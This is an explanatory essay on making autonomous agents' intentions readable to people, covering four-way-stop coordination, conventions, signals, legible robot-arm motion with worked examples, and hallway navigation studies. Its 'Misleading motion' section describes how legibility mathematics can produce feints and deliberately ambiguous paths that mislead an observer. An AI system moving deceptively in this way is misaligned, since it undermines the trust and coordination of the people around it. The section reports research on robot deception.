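# Making an AI agent's intentions readable to the people who must coordinate with it

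## What it takes for people to read an agent's intention

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, define an agent as an autonomous AI system that can sense, reason and act to achieve goals. Their examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and virtual assistants that coordinate people's schedules. People who share a road, a corridor or a task with such an agent have to guess what it will do next, because their own best move depends on it. Intention here means only the goal an agent is pursuing and the steps it is about to take toward it. Guessing is easy when the behavior people expect, the behavior that shows the agent's intention most clearly and the behavior the rules prescribe are the same, as they often are. When they differ, somebody has to decide which one the agent should follow.

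### Two cars at a four-way stop

Two cars on crossing streets reach their stop lines at the same moment, and both drivers want to go straight. Only one can cross at a time. Each driver would like to go first but would much rather go second than crash, and neither gains anything if both wait. So each has to predict what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same.

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. These are the payoffs to one driver; the other driver's are the mirror image.

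| | The other waits | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| She goes | 1 | −10 |
| She waits | −1 | 0 |

Let p be her estimate of the probability that the other driver will wait. On average, going is then worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, and waiting is worth −p. Going is better only if 11p − 10 is greater than −p, so p must exceed 10/12, or about 83%. A driver who thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will wait should therefore wait.

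The confidence she needs depends on how bad each outcome is. If the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 10, she needs to be about 98% confident. If the penalty for a standoff is 5 instead of 1, which is one way to represent impatience, she needs to be only 62.5% confident.

Seeing a car stop may not make another driver 83% confident that it will wait. Every car is supposed to stop at a four-way stop, including those about to pull away, so stopping does little to show whether a driver will wait or go. Two cautious drivers can therefore both stay put because each underestimates how willing the other is to wait. Wrongly assuming that the other driver will yield is worse. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a review of how road users interact, identifies the assumption that another driver will yield as a key factor in fatal intersection crashes.

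When two drivers have no information about each other's intentions, the game has an equilibrium in which each goes one time in six, just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and waiting. If they choose independently at those odds, then in 36 encounters, on average, both wait 25 times, one goes while the other waits 10 times, and they crash once. The average payoff is −5/6, so either driver would do better by always giving way to one who always goes.

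The four-way stop resembles "Telephone Tag", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Two people are cut off mid-call, and each would prefer the other to ring back and pay, but would sooner pay than not talk. They fail to connect if both ring, because each gets a busy signal, or if both wait. The four-way stop also resembles Chicken, the game of two drivers who each hope the other will swerve, but less closely. In Chicken, both players do reasonably well if both back down, whereas at the four-way stop each driver does worse if both wait than if he lets the other through.

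In *The Courtesy Game*, Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues (2025) studied the politeness problem in the laboratory, using a game modelled on two cars meeting where a street narrows. If both drive, they slow each other down, and if both wait, both get the worst result. The efficient solution over many rounds is to take turns. Among pairs who played ten rounds together, some players tried to start taking turns and some partners followed, but few pairs managed it. Mutual waiting was more common in these pairs than among players who met a new partner each round. The researchers conclude that courtesy needs explicit rules of conduct. However, their players could not communicate or watch each other begin to move, as drivers can, so the result applies best to a driver facing a car that gives no sign of what it will do.

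### Rules and conventions

A rule can settle who goes first before either driver moves. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives the right of way to the first vehicle to arrive and, in a tie, to the vehicle on the right, including at intersections with stop signs on all four corners. The general tie-break for intersections is also law, since *Vehicle Code section 21800*, as published by Public.Law, requires the driver on the left to yield. If both drivers know the rule, trust each other to follow it and agree that they tied, the driver on the right can set p near 1 and go.

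Each of those three conditions can fail separately. Two drivers may disagree about who stopped first. If four cars arrive together, each has another car on its right, so the tie-break doesn't determine who goes first. The California DMV also tells drivers never to assume that others will give them the right-of-way, and to give up their own when that helps prevent a collision. This is good advice for one driver, but if two drivers both follow it, they are back in the standoff.

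A convention is in force because people follow it, whereas a written rule is in force because some authority issued it, whether or not anybody obeys. Conventions are shared habits that people use to coordinate, such as passing on one side, and they need not be written down. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably the received view. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in a recurring situation that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and wants everyone to follow as long as nearly everyone does. Some other regularity must also have been able to serve in its place. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States fits this definition, and it is also the law.

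Law and convention need not match. An engineer can look up a statute and write it into a car's software, but she can learn a convention only by watching the people who follow it, and it may change from one town to the next. A convention is also more than a statistical pattern, because breaking it has social consequences. Critics of Lewis, among them Margaret Gilbert, object that his account leaves out the sense that people *ought* to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's partial answer, which is that once others expect a person to conform and prefer that she does, they tend to respond to a breach with reproach or distrust. People will probably react in much the same way to a machine that breaks a local convention, even if it follows the statute.

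Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have proposed a variant that suits intersections particularly well, in which a convention ties everyone's choices to something everyone can observe, such as the color of a traffic signal. In the game above, a light that was green for each street half the time would give each driver an average of 0.5, compared with −5/6 for drivers with nothing to guide their choices. Which driver is on the right can serve the same purpose as the light, provided that both drivers are looking.

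### Movement and signals

Where rule and habit leave some doubt, people show each other what they intend to do. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* instructs drivers at a four-way stop to stop, yield to any pedestrians, and then "roll slowly forward to show your intent to proceed". This is implicit communication, which shows intention through the action itself, by speed, position, gaps or timing. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of research on connected self-driving cars, uses slowing slightly to let someone in as the standard example. Explicit communication shows intention through a separate signal: a light, text, a sound, a gesture or a message.

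Not all researchers separate explicit from implicit communication this way. Markkula and colleagues found that definitions varied from author to author, and *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) records one usage in which explicit communication must be deliberate and unambiguous, while implicit communication depends on context. It is clearer to ask whether the message is in the movement itself or in a separate signal, because the other test misclassifies some behaviors. The Manitoba driver's roll forward is a movement, but it is deliberate. Most people would call a flash of the headlights explicit, but it is ambiguous. In the behaviors that Markkula and colleagues collected from field research, it can mean that the driver is yielding, that the driver intends to go first, or that a slower car ahead should speed up.

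The division matters because movement commits a driver to an action in a way that a lamp does not. A car that creeps into the intersection shows that it is going by starting to go, but a lamp can light up while the car does something else. People want both, as when a driver yields by letting another road user go first and making clear that they are doing so. If the driver only waits, a pedestrian may stay standing at the curb.

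Human drivers often manage the second half with a glance or a wave, which a driverless car cannot offer. Manufacturers can try to fill the gap with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a light, screen or speaker on the vehicle that signals to people outside it. These displays can lead to overtrust, which is relying on an agent's signal more than its reliability warrants. For example, a pedestrian overtrusts a glowing panel if they step out because of it without checking that the car is slowing down. To learn how people behave when the driver is missing, researchers also run hidden-driver studies, field experiments in which a concealed human drives a car that appears to have no driver.

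### From an action to a goal

Movement can convey a message only because people so readily see a purpose in it, but almost any action fits many purposes. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend in a kitchen who pours water from a bottle into a cup. She might be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone.

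In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely propose that observers get around this by assuming that people act efficiently. Observers treat an action as a means to an end if it is the best way to reach that end in the circumstances. In one example, someone moves toward an object, leaps on the way and stops beside it. The leap makes sense as part of getting to the object if there was a barrier to clear. If the floor was empty, the observer has to look for another explanation.

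In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) describe the same process as planning in reverse. An observer has a rough idea of how a sensible person would pursue each of several goals, and works backward from what the person did to the goal that would best explain it. In their example, a woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just mailed a letter and set off on her next errand. Either explanation would make her movement reasonable, and what the observer already knows about people and streets helps them choose between the two. The theory assumes only that people act approximately rationally, because real people sometimes hesitate.

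People can read an agent's intentions without deciding whether it has a mind. Csibra and Gergely argue that the reasoning can rely entirely on facts about the world (where the agent is, what stands in its way, where it ends up) and that even infants apply it to robots, boxes and shapes on a screen. People will therefore read a driverless car this way whether or not its designers planned for it.

They will also misread it, because the assumption works only if the observer knows what the agent is responding to. Suppose a car brakes for a plastic bag that its sensors have mistaken for an obstacle. A pedestrian at the curb has not noticed the bag. The most sensible reason she can see for the car to brake is to let her cross, so she steps out as it picks up speed again.

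### Legible, predictable and rule-correct

An observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions, or its actions from its goal, and each direction gives a different standard for good behavior. Legible behavior lets an observer quickly and confidently infer what the agent intends. Predictable behavior matches what an observer who already knows the agent's goal would expect. Rule-correct behavior complies with the written rules or instructions in force, whether or not people expect it.

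Legibility differs from predictability, and roboticists have described the difference mathematically for robot arms. A driver approaching a crosswalk also illustrates it. If she brakes early and stops ten meters short, her behavior is legible because the pedestrian knows at once that she is yielding. But it is less predictable, because a passenger who knew she meant to yield would have expected her to stop at the line and may wonder what is wrong. If she brakes late and smoothly and stops at the line, the passenger notices nothing unusual, but the pedestrian is unsure until the last second whether she will yield.

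Behavior can follow the rules and still be hard to predict. California instructs drivers to stop at a yellow light if they can do so safely. A driver who obeys may still startle the driver behind, who knows the first driver is in a hurry to get across town and expected both cars to go through.

Following the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for making an intention readable. A pedestrian who strides off the curb against a raised-hand signal makes his intention obvious, though he has no right to cross. A car that has stopped at an intersection as the rules require shows almost nothing about what it will do next. According to The Week, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because it kept waiting for human drivers to come to a complete stop, while they kept inching forward.

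Which standard matters most depends partly on whether the observer is the agent's principal (the person it works for) or a bystander (anyone else its actions affect). The passenger in a driverless taxi chose the destination and can check each turn against it, so predictable driving is enough to reassure her. The driver across the intersection doesn't know where the taxi is headed. She has a second or two to get from "it has stopped" to better than 83%, and she can go only by what the car does in front of her.

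## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

A robot and a person are clearing a table together, and the robot begins to reach for one of the last two objects. If the person can tell early which one it is reaching for, she can pick up the other instead of waiting. This is simpler than the four-way stop, because the robot has already chosen and only the person has to guess. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa used this situation in *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* to define legible and predictable motion mathematically. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) presents the theory and experiments at greater length.

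The term "legible" is borrowed from handwriting. People write a diary in whatever hand comes easily, and a friend who opened it would expect that. They make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the page. A robot arm's straight reach is like the handwriting in the diary, because it is the easy motion and the one people would expect.

### From goal to path, and from path to goal

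An observer who knows which object the robot is reaching for will expect it to move there efficiently, as in Csibra and Gergely's theory. To use this expectation, the robot's planner needs a cost function C, which assigns lower numbers to more efficient paths. C measures efficiency as the observer sees it, which may have little to do with the energy the motors use. C could be the length of the path, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the squared speed of the motion, added up over time, which also favors a smooth, direct reach. The most predictable path to a goal G is the one with the lowest C, and they score the predictability of any path as exp(−C), which falls toward zero as C rises.

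An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction, from the part of the path she has seen to the goal. Bayes' rule describes how:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the probability she gave goal G before the robot moved. If she had no reason to favor either object, it is one half for both. The other term is the probability that a robot heading for G would begin this way, which is harder to calculate.

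The derivation assumes that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, P(path) ∝ exp(−C), so a slightly roundabout reach is unlikely but not impossible. The observer has just seen the hand move from the start S to its present position Q. She needs to know what share of the total probability of all paths from S to the goal G belongs to those that begin with this movement. Because costs add up along a path, that share equals exp(−C(S→Q)) times the sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G, divided by the sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G.

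Both sums cover infinitely many paths. A standard shortcut, Laplace's method, replaces each with a constant times the term for its cheapest path. If C* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points, the constants cancel and the result is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ [exp(−C(S→Q) − C*(Q→G)) / exp(−C*(S→G))] × P(G)

The fraction depends on how much effort the robot has wasted if G is its goal. That waste is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to reach G from the current position, minus the least effort the whole trip could have taken. The more waste a goal implies, the less probable it is.

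A legible path should make the true goal probable early on, so the legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to the beginning:

Legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Here G is the robot's true goal and T is the duration of the movement. The weight f(t) shrinks steadily to zero because the goal is obvious by the time the hand arrives. To find a legible path, the planner starts from the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The result usually swings wide of the other object. This exaggeration, a classic principle of animation, came out of the optimization; Dragan and Srinivasa did not program it in.

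### A worked example

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the target object is at (2, 10) and the other object is at (−2, 10). The cost function is path length, and the observer initially thinks either object is equally likely to be the target.

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (1, 5), 5.10 units from the right-hand object and 5.83 from the left-hand one. The distance already covered is the same for either object, and both objects are equally far from the start, so those terms cancel and only the 0.73 difference in remaining distance matters. The odds in favor of the right-hand object are exp(0.73) to 1, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 0.68.

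Now suppose the hand swings out to (2.5, 5) before turning toward the object. The remaining distances are 5.02 and 6.73, the odds are about 5.5 to 1, and the probability is 0.85. The path is 4% longer, at 10.62 units instead of 10.20.

| | Straight path, at (1, 5) | Bent path, at (2.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste if the right-hand object is the goal | 0 | 0.42 |
| Waste if the left-hand object is the goal | 0.73 | 2.12 |
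| Probability of the right-hand object | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Legibility score of the whole path, at constant speed | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The bent path is a worse way to reach the right-hand object than the straight path, but it is a much worse way to reach the left-hand one, and the observer compares how well the path suits each object. If she needs to be 83% sure before she acts, like the driver at the four-way stop, she reaches that confidence just past the midpoint of the bent path, but only after almost three quarters of the straight one.

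How much the robot needs to exaggerate depends on the scene. If everything in the example were half as far away, the probability midway along the straight path would be only 0.59. Dragan and Srinivasa explain that when objects are near, the robot could still switch to the other one with only a small detour, so it has to exaggerate more. It also has to exaggerate more when the objects are close together. With three objects in a row, however, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighbor. In one of their examples with an obstacle, the legible path runs closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because the goal is on that side.

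### What 432 viewers expected

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants watched videos of a reach toward one of two objects that stood close together. The reacher was a moving dot (the "point robot"), a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human. For each reacher, the researchers made one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score. They slowed the videos down, and they cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't infer the goal from the human's gaze.

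Some participants knew the goal. They imagined the path they expected, drew it, watched the video, and rated how well it matched on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one. The other participants did not know the goal, and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Wrong answers scored zero, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones. Guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5.

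Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's responses in each case. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the results as partial support for the theory, mainly because of HERB.

People expected the dot to move in a straight line, and they rated the straight path as the better match. The researchers report the same for the human, but the p-value they print for that comparison is 0.28, which would not support it and may be a misprint for 0.028. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as close to what they had expected, even though it was supposed to be less predictable. Some had drawn straight lines, while others had drawn something more like the legible path.

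To find out why, the researchers asked five local people without technical backgrounds how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each imagined a different path. One expected the hand to come in from the right because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach naturally and would move one joint at a time, tracing two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object as a prop.

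All five could have been reasoning as the theory assumes, from a goal to an efficient way of reaching it, but they disagreed about what was efficient for a machine with that body. The mathematics takes C as given. Almost everyone assumes the same C for a dot on a screen, but people differ when the robot is unfamiliar, so a planner that assumes a single C will be wrong about many of the people watching.

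Dragan and Srinivasa suggest two remedies, which could be combined. The robot could learn C from people's demonstrations, or people could get used to how the robot moves. In their early results, familiarization helped when the robot's motion was fairly natural, but much less when it was not.

### How far to exaggerate

The legibility score sets no limit on how much the robot exaggerates. Suppose the hand in the worked example swings out to (10, 5) before coming back to the object. Its path is then twice as long as the straight one, and the computed probability that it is reaching for the right-hand object is 0.97. A wider swing would raise that probability further, toward a limit of 0.98, but a person at the table watching such a motion would more likely conclude that the robot had broken down.

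The formula doesn't capture this because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. Suppose the observer also considers that the robot might be doing something else, and gives this possibility a fixed weight of 0.05, where a path that wastes nothing has a weight of 1. At (2.5, 5), "something else" has a probability of only 6%, and the bend still helps. At (10, 5), its probability is more than 99%, because the path makes no sense as a way to reach either object.

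*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) addresses this problem with a planner that maximizes legibility only among paths for which C is at most a limit β. Dragan and Srinivasa call this set of paths a "trust region" because the model of the observer is trustworthy only inside it. When the path reaches the limit, the planner in effect subtracts a multiple of C from the legibility score, so it exaggerates further only if the gain in legibility exceeds the penalty. In the worked example, a limit of 10.7 on path length would allow the bend through (2.5, 5) and rule out the detour through (10, 5).

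To choose the cap, β, the researchers made seven paths for the point robot. One was the most predictable path, and the other six had caps that doubled from 10 to 320, in units of their squared-speed cost. They recruited 320 people online, each of whom watched one path in a 28-second video and stopped it when confident of the goal. After excluding incomplete responses and people who failed an attention check, they had 297 participants. Legibility rose with the cap up to β = 40 and then levelled off. They had predicted that it would fall beyond that point, but they found no significant fall.

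The distribution of scores suggested why. With the wildest path, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so letting them choose when to answer had hidden any confusion they felt midway. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal, rate their confidence in it, and rate how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither object. Confidence was highest at β = 40 and lower for both the most predictable path and β = 320. The belief in "neither" was significantly stronger at β = 320 than at β = 40.

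The evidence for a limit therefore comes mainly from the follow-up, and the value of 40 comes from one dot in one scene. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right β as an open problem. They suspect it should be lower for human movement, because viewers of the human arm in the earlier experiment seemed to lose confidence when it moved even slightly oddly.

### Making tea with the robot

A faster guess about a robot's goal is of little use unless it changes what people do, and people may act differently beside a robot than when watching a video. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*). The robot fetched one of several colored cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients that went with that color. Participants could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

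Each round had four orders. Participants had to infer the cup for the first and third orders, and knew it in advance for the other two. The cups stood far apart in the first order. In the third, they were close together and farther from the robot, which made this order the main test. Every participant did one round with each of three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only reaches the goal without hitting anything. All three took the same time. The functional paths came from a planner that samples the space at random, and the researchers picked the least legible ones it produced. The comparison with functional motion therefore shows ordinary planning at its least legible, not its typical results.

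The comparison between legible and predictable motion is fairer. In the third order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. Legible motion made no difference in the first order, where the straight reach was already clear. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion overall, but they did not rate it significantly higher than predictable motion for fluency, trust or safety.

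Participants didn't finish the task significantly sooner with legible motion either. Fifteen of the 18 took less time, but the average saving was too small to rule out chance. In the videos, some participants identified the cup early and began gathering the ingredients, then paused to look back at the robot and check. They didn't yet fully rely on their early prediction. People might check less after a week with the robot than after a few minutes, but the study was too short to show this.

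The researchers expected participants to find the legible motion clearer but the straight reach more predictable. Instead, participants tended to rate the legible motion higher on both, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.91). Some called the exaggerated motion "natural" or "direct". Others complained, incorrectly, that the straight reach had first gone toward the wrong cup.

Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalizing, so that a movement that had helped them later seemed like the one they would have expected. They tested this online by asking 16 people which of two videos better matched their expectations, without having them guess the robot's goal. About 70% of the choices went to the predictable motion. So people who need to know what a robot is about to do may not mind, or even notice, a slightly unexpected movement. Asking them after a shared task whether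 the robot behaved as expected is therefore a poor way to measure predictability.

The researchers recommend legible motion where people have to coordinate with the robot in ambiguous situations. They recommend predictable motion where people work close to the robot but don't need to guess its goal, because surprises would only make those people uncomfortable. The study doesn't cover cases where the robot also has to respond to the person, as it must when the two are walking toward each other.

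### What later work changed

The theory assumes an observer who sees everything. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa instead planned motions for a person watching from a particular place. The viewpoint matters because a sideways bend that is obvious from behind the robot may be almost invisible to someone sitting at its side.

Dragan and Srinivasa have also applied the same mathematics to pointing gestures. They mention other researchers who used it for the flight of small drones and for a robot's requests for help, where the aim is to choose words that fit only the help the robot needs.

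*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while software predicts her target and helps move the arm toward it. She knows her goal but not whether the software has predicted it correctly. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help toward one looks like efficient help toward the other. Like a bystander, she can't tell which object the arm is aiming for, so she has to keep steering in case the prediction is wrong.

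Their software chooses its movement at every instant. For each possible movement, it compares how likely a person would be to make it if she were heading for the guessed target with how likely she would be to make it if she were heading for the most easily confused alternative. It favors movements for which the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is large. In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two neighboring targets the software had guessed. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96% with medium legibility and 99% with strong legibility.

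Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their effort on the controls by 27% and lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The reduced effort is probably worth the extra time for somebody who finds a joystick tiring. But in the simulation, some participants found the strongest setting too assertive, and on average people rated it no better to work with than the medium one. This limit differs from the one Dragan and Srinivasa found, because people understood the movement and still disliked it. Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the software has high confidence in the wrong object. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but their software takes more control as its confidence rises, so the user might have to work against it.

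If the right amount of exaggeration varies, a robot needs a way to adjust it. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). It uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path step by step, and it learned from a large set of curves that the researchers had ranked by legibility. At a setting of 1, its paths were about as legible as those of an earlier generator that could produce only legible ones, and it always reached the target. However, the researchers tested it only in simulation and measured legibility with formulas, so it is unknown whether a person would notice the difference between settings of 0.4 and 0.8.

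Legibility should also help people who supervise robots, since someone who sees early where an arm is going can stop it before it makes a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched an arm put colored shapes into matching holes 64 times and could push it onto the right course. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of the trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

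Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgment of when the arm was about to fail. The arm's track record mattered more. Surprisingly, people left more of the bad robot's coming mistakes uncorrected (11%, compared with 3% for the good robot) and made unnecessary corrections in more of the good robot's successful attempts (10%, compared with 2% for the bad one). Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

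With only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a modest effect of legibility. The task may also have given legibility little chance to help, because in half of the planned failures the arm was going to miss the holes and put the shape down near the correct one. Legible motion helps people tell one candidate goal from another, but a near miss looks much like a success until the end. Legibility also had a drawback for the robot's learning. Researchers often assume that a harder push means a more precise correction, but with the bad robot this relationship was significantly weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion.

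Corrections may also help researchers find out how people judge a robot's motion, the problem that HERB exposed. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to estimate how they valued a robot's behavior from moment to moment. The robot's behavior before people stepped in was most useful for predicting corrections, while the changes they made were most useful for inferring their goal. The combined model also worked for people whose data it had not learned from. These estimates capture what people want a robot to do, which may differ from what they expect it to do, so they are still not the C of the legibility formula.

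### Misleading motion

A robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also mislead her. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the step from measuring legibility to producing it as "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this", and the mathematics doesn't require that belief to be true. If the planner maximizes the probability the observer assigns to the wrong object, while still requiring the hand to end at the right one, the result is a feint. Dragan and Srinivasa name deliberately ambiguous and deceptive motion as possible applications, and Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) extends the theory to deception.

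In the worked example, the hand could swing left to (−2.5, 5) before crossing to the right-hand object. At that point the observer gives the wrong object a probability of 0.85, the same probability she gave the right one on the honest bent path. But the deceptive path is 21% longer than the straight one, while the honest bent path is only 4% longer. This is one reason to trust movement more than a lamp, which is equally easy to light whether or not its message is true.

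Hiding a goal lengthens the path much less than lying about it. If the hand travels straight up the middle to (0, 8) before turning toward its object, the observer gives each object a 50% chance of being the target for most of the movement, and the path is only 6% longer than the direct one. Shi and colleagues point out that a robot facing an adversary may benefit from such ambiguity, which the lower half of their dial produces.

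A robot can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. The functional motion in the tea study came from a planner that did not account for observers, although the researchers had picked its least legible paths. One participant said the robot had "tricked me", and others thought it was playing with them or had its own agenda.

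## A robot passing people in a hallway

A robot and a person are heading toward each other along a narrow hallway. They pass easily if both keep right or both keep left, but end up face to face if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Unlike the drivers at the four-way stop, neither has to let the other go first, and often either side will do. They only need to pick matching sides, but they have to do it while moving and responding to each other.

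*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that passing can go wrong. In the "reciprocal dance", the robot mispredicts a person's movement and surprises her, she reacts in a way it also fails to predict, and both sway from side to side. In the "freezing robot problem", the robot overestimates how uncertain people's movements are, finds no path that looks safe, and stops. A robot can avoid freezing by counting on people to cooperate, but they can cooperate only if they can tell how it is going to pass them.

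A person passing a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will take. Knowing its destination doesn't help much, because she can already see that it is going to the far end. Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper therefore argued in *Social Momentum* (2018) that a robot among pedestrians should signal how it will avoid them. They designed a planner to do this and tested it mainly in simulation.

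### Five versions of the same robot

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared the two kinds of signal with people who were also walking. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Their 45 participants, whose average age was 22, played factory inspectors who walked back and forth to put colored stickers on easels at either end. A wheeled robot always traveled the other way, so participants met it head-on at every crossing. Each participant did five trials of six crossings, with a different program controlling the robot in each trial.

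All five programs used the same planner. Twenty times a second, it simulated 250 possible movements over the next three seconds, assuming that the person would keep her current speed and direction. It scored these movements for safety and progress, and four of the programs added a reward for making the robot's intention clear. Three of those four calculated the reward with a version of the legibility formula for robot arms. The programs differed in what they treated as the intention:

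- The destination robot's possible goals were the two ends of the hallway. The straight path to one end leads directly away from the other, so the most efficient path was also the most legible.
- The fixed-side robot's possible goals were points to the left and right of the hallway's end. The researchers assigned it one side at random, and it kept to that side throughout the encounter.
- The adaptive-side robot used the same two points, but it steered toward the side that the person seemed less likely to take, judging by her movement so far.
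- The social-momentum robot also adapted to the person, but it worked out the side from both parties' movements together.
- The fifth robot gave no signal. It headed for the end of the hallway and avoided collisions.

Social momentum takes its name from angular momentum. Seen from above, two walkers who pass each other turn around the point midway between them, counterclockwise if both keep right and clockwise if both keep left, so the sign of their angular momentum shows which side they are passing on. Its size grows with the sideways gap between their paths and the speed at which they approach, and it is zero if they are heading straight at each other. The planner rewards movements that increase the angular momentum in its current direction. If the person drifts slightly to her right, the robot moves to its right, and it soon becomes obvious which side they will pass on.

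### Settling on a side

To measure how early each encounter was resolved, Goyal and colleagues repeatedly calculated how close the robot and the person would come if neither changed speed or direction. If Δp is the robot's position relative to the person and Δv is its relative velocity, their closest approach is τ = −(Δp·Δv)/|Δv|² seconds away, at a distance of |Δp + τΔv|. They counted an encounter as resolved once this predicted distance reached 0.8 meters, center to center, and did not fall below that again. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had not changed its velocity.

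| | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Participants walked at about 1.1 meters per second and the robot moved at no more than 0.33, so 1.63 seconds corresponds to a gap of roughly 2.3 meters, and 0.28 seconds to about 40 centimeters. Social momentum settled conflicts significantly earlier than the other two side-signaling programs, and all three settled them significantly earlier than the destination robot or the robot without a signal. Even with social momentum, people did more than three quarters of the avoiding, so the robot's sidestep probably accounts for only part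 of the improvement.

People also sped up and slowed down less beside the three side-signaling robots. They rated the two adaptive robots as more competent than the robot without a signal, but rated the fixed-side robot the same as the one without a signal. One participant complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style", so a robot can apparently make its side clear and still annoy people by ignoring which side they walk on.

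Signaling the destination was no better than giving no signal. People already knew where the robot was going, and the robot that signaled its destination did significantly less of the avoiding, probably because its reward for clarity favored the straight path and so penalized every sidestep.

The programs did not differ significantly in how winding people's paths were, or in people's ratings of effort, time pressure and their own performance. More surprisingly, no program made people significantly more likely to report that they could quickly and accurately tell "where the robot wants to go". The wording may explain this, because the hallway had only two ends and everybody knew where the robot was going. Asking which side it would pass on might have produced a different result.

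Goyal and colleagues analyzed the timing and avoidance measures after finding no difference on this question, so those analyses are exploratory. They show that people coordinated better with the side-signaling robots, but they don't directly show what people had inferred. The researchers also tuned each program separately, and social momentum produced the widest and earliest sidesteps, so its lead over the other two may come partly from how far the robot moved.

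### Clarity and the usual side

Many places have a convention about which side to pass on, but in the hallway study, following it didn't go with better coordination. The person and the robot passed on the conventional side in 69% of encounters, far more than chance would produce. The rate was 81% for the destination robot and 76% for the robot without a signal, both of which left the choice of side to the person. The fixed-side robot was assigned its side at random and went against the convention about half the time, yet it settled conflicts almost a second earlier than the robot without a signal.

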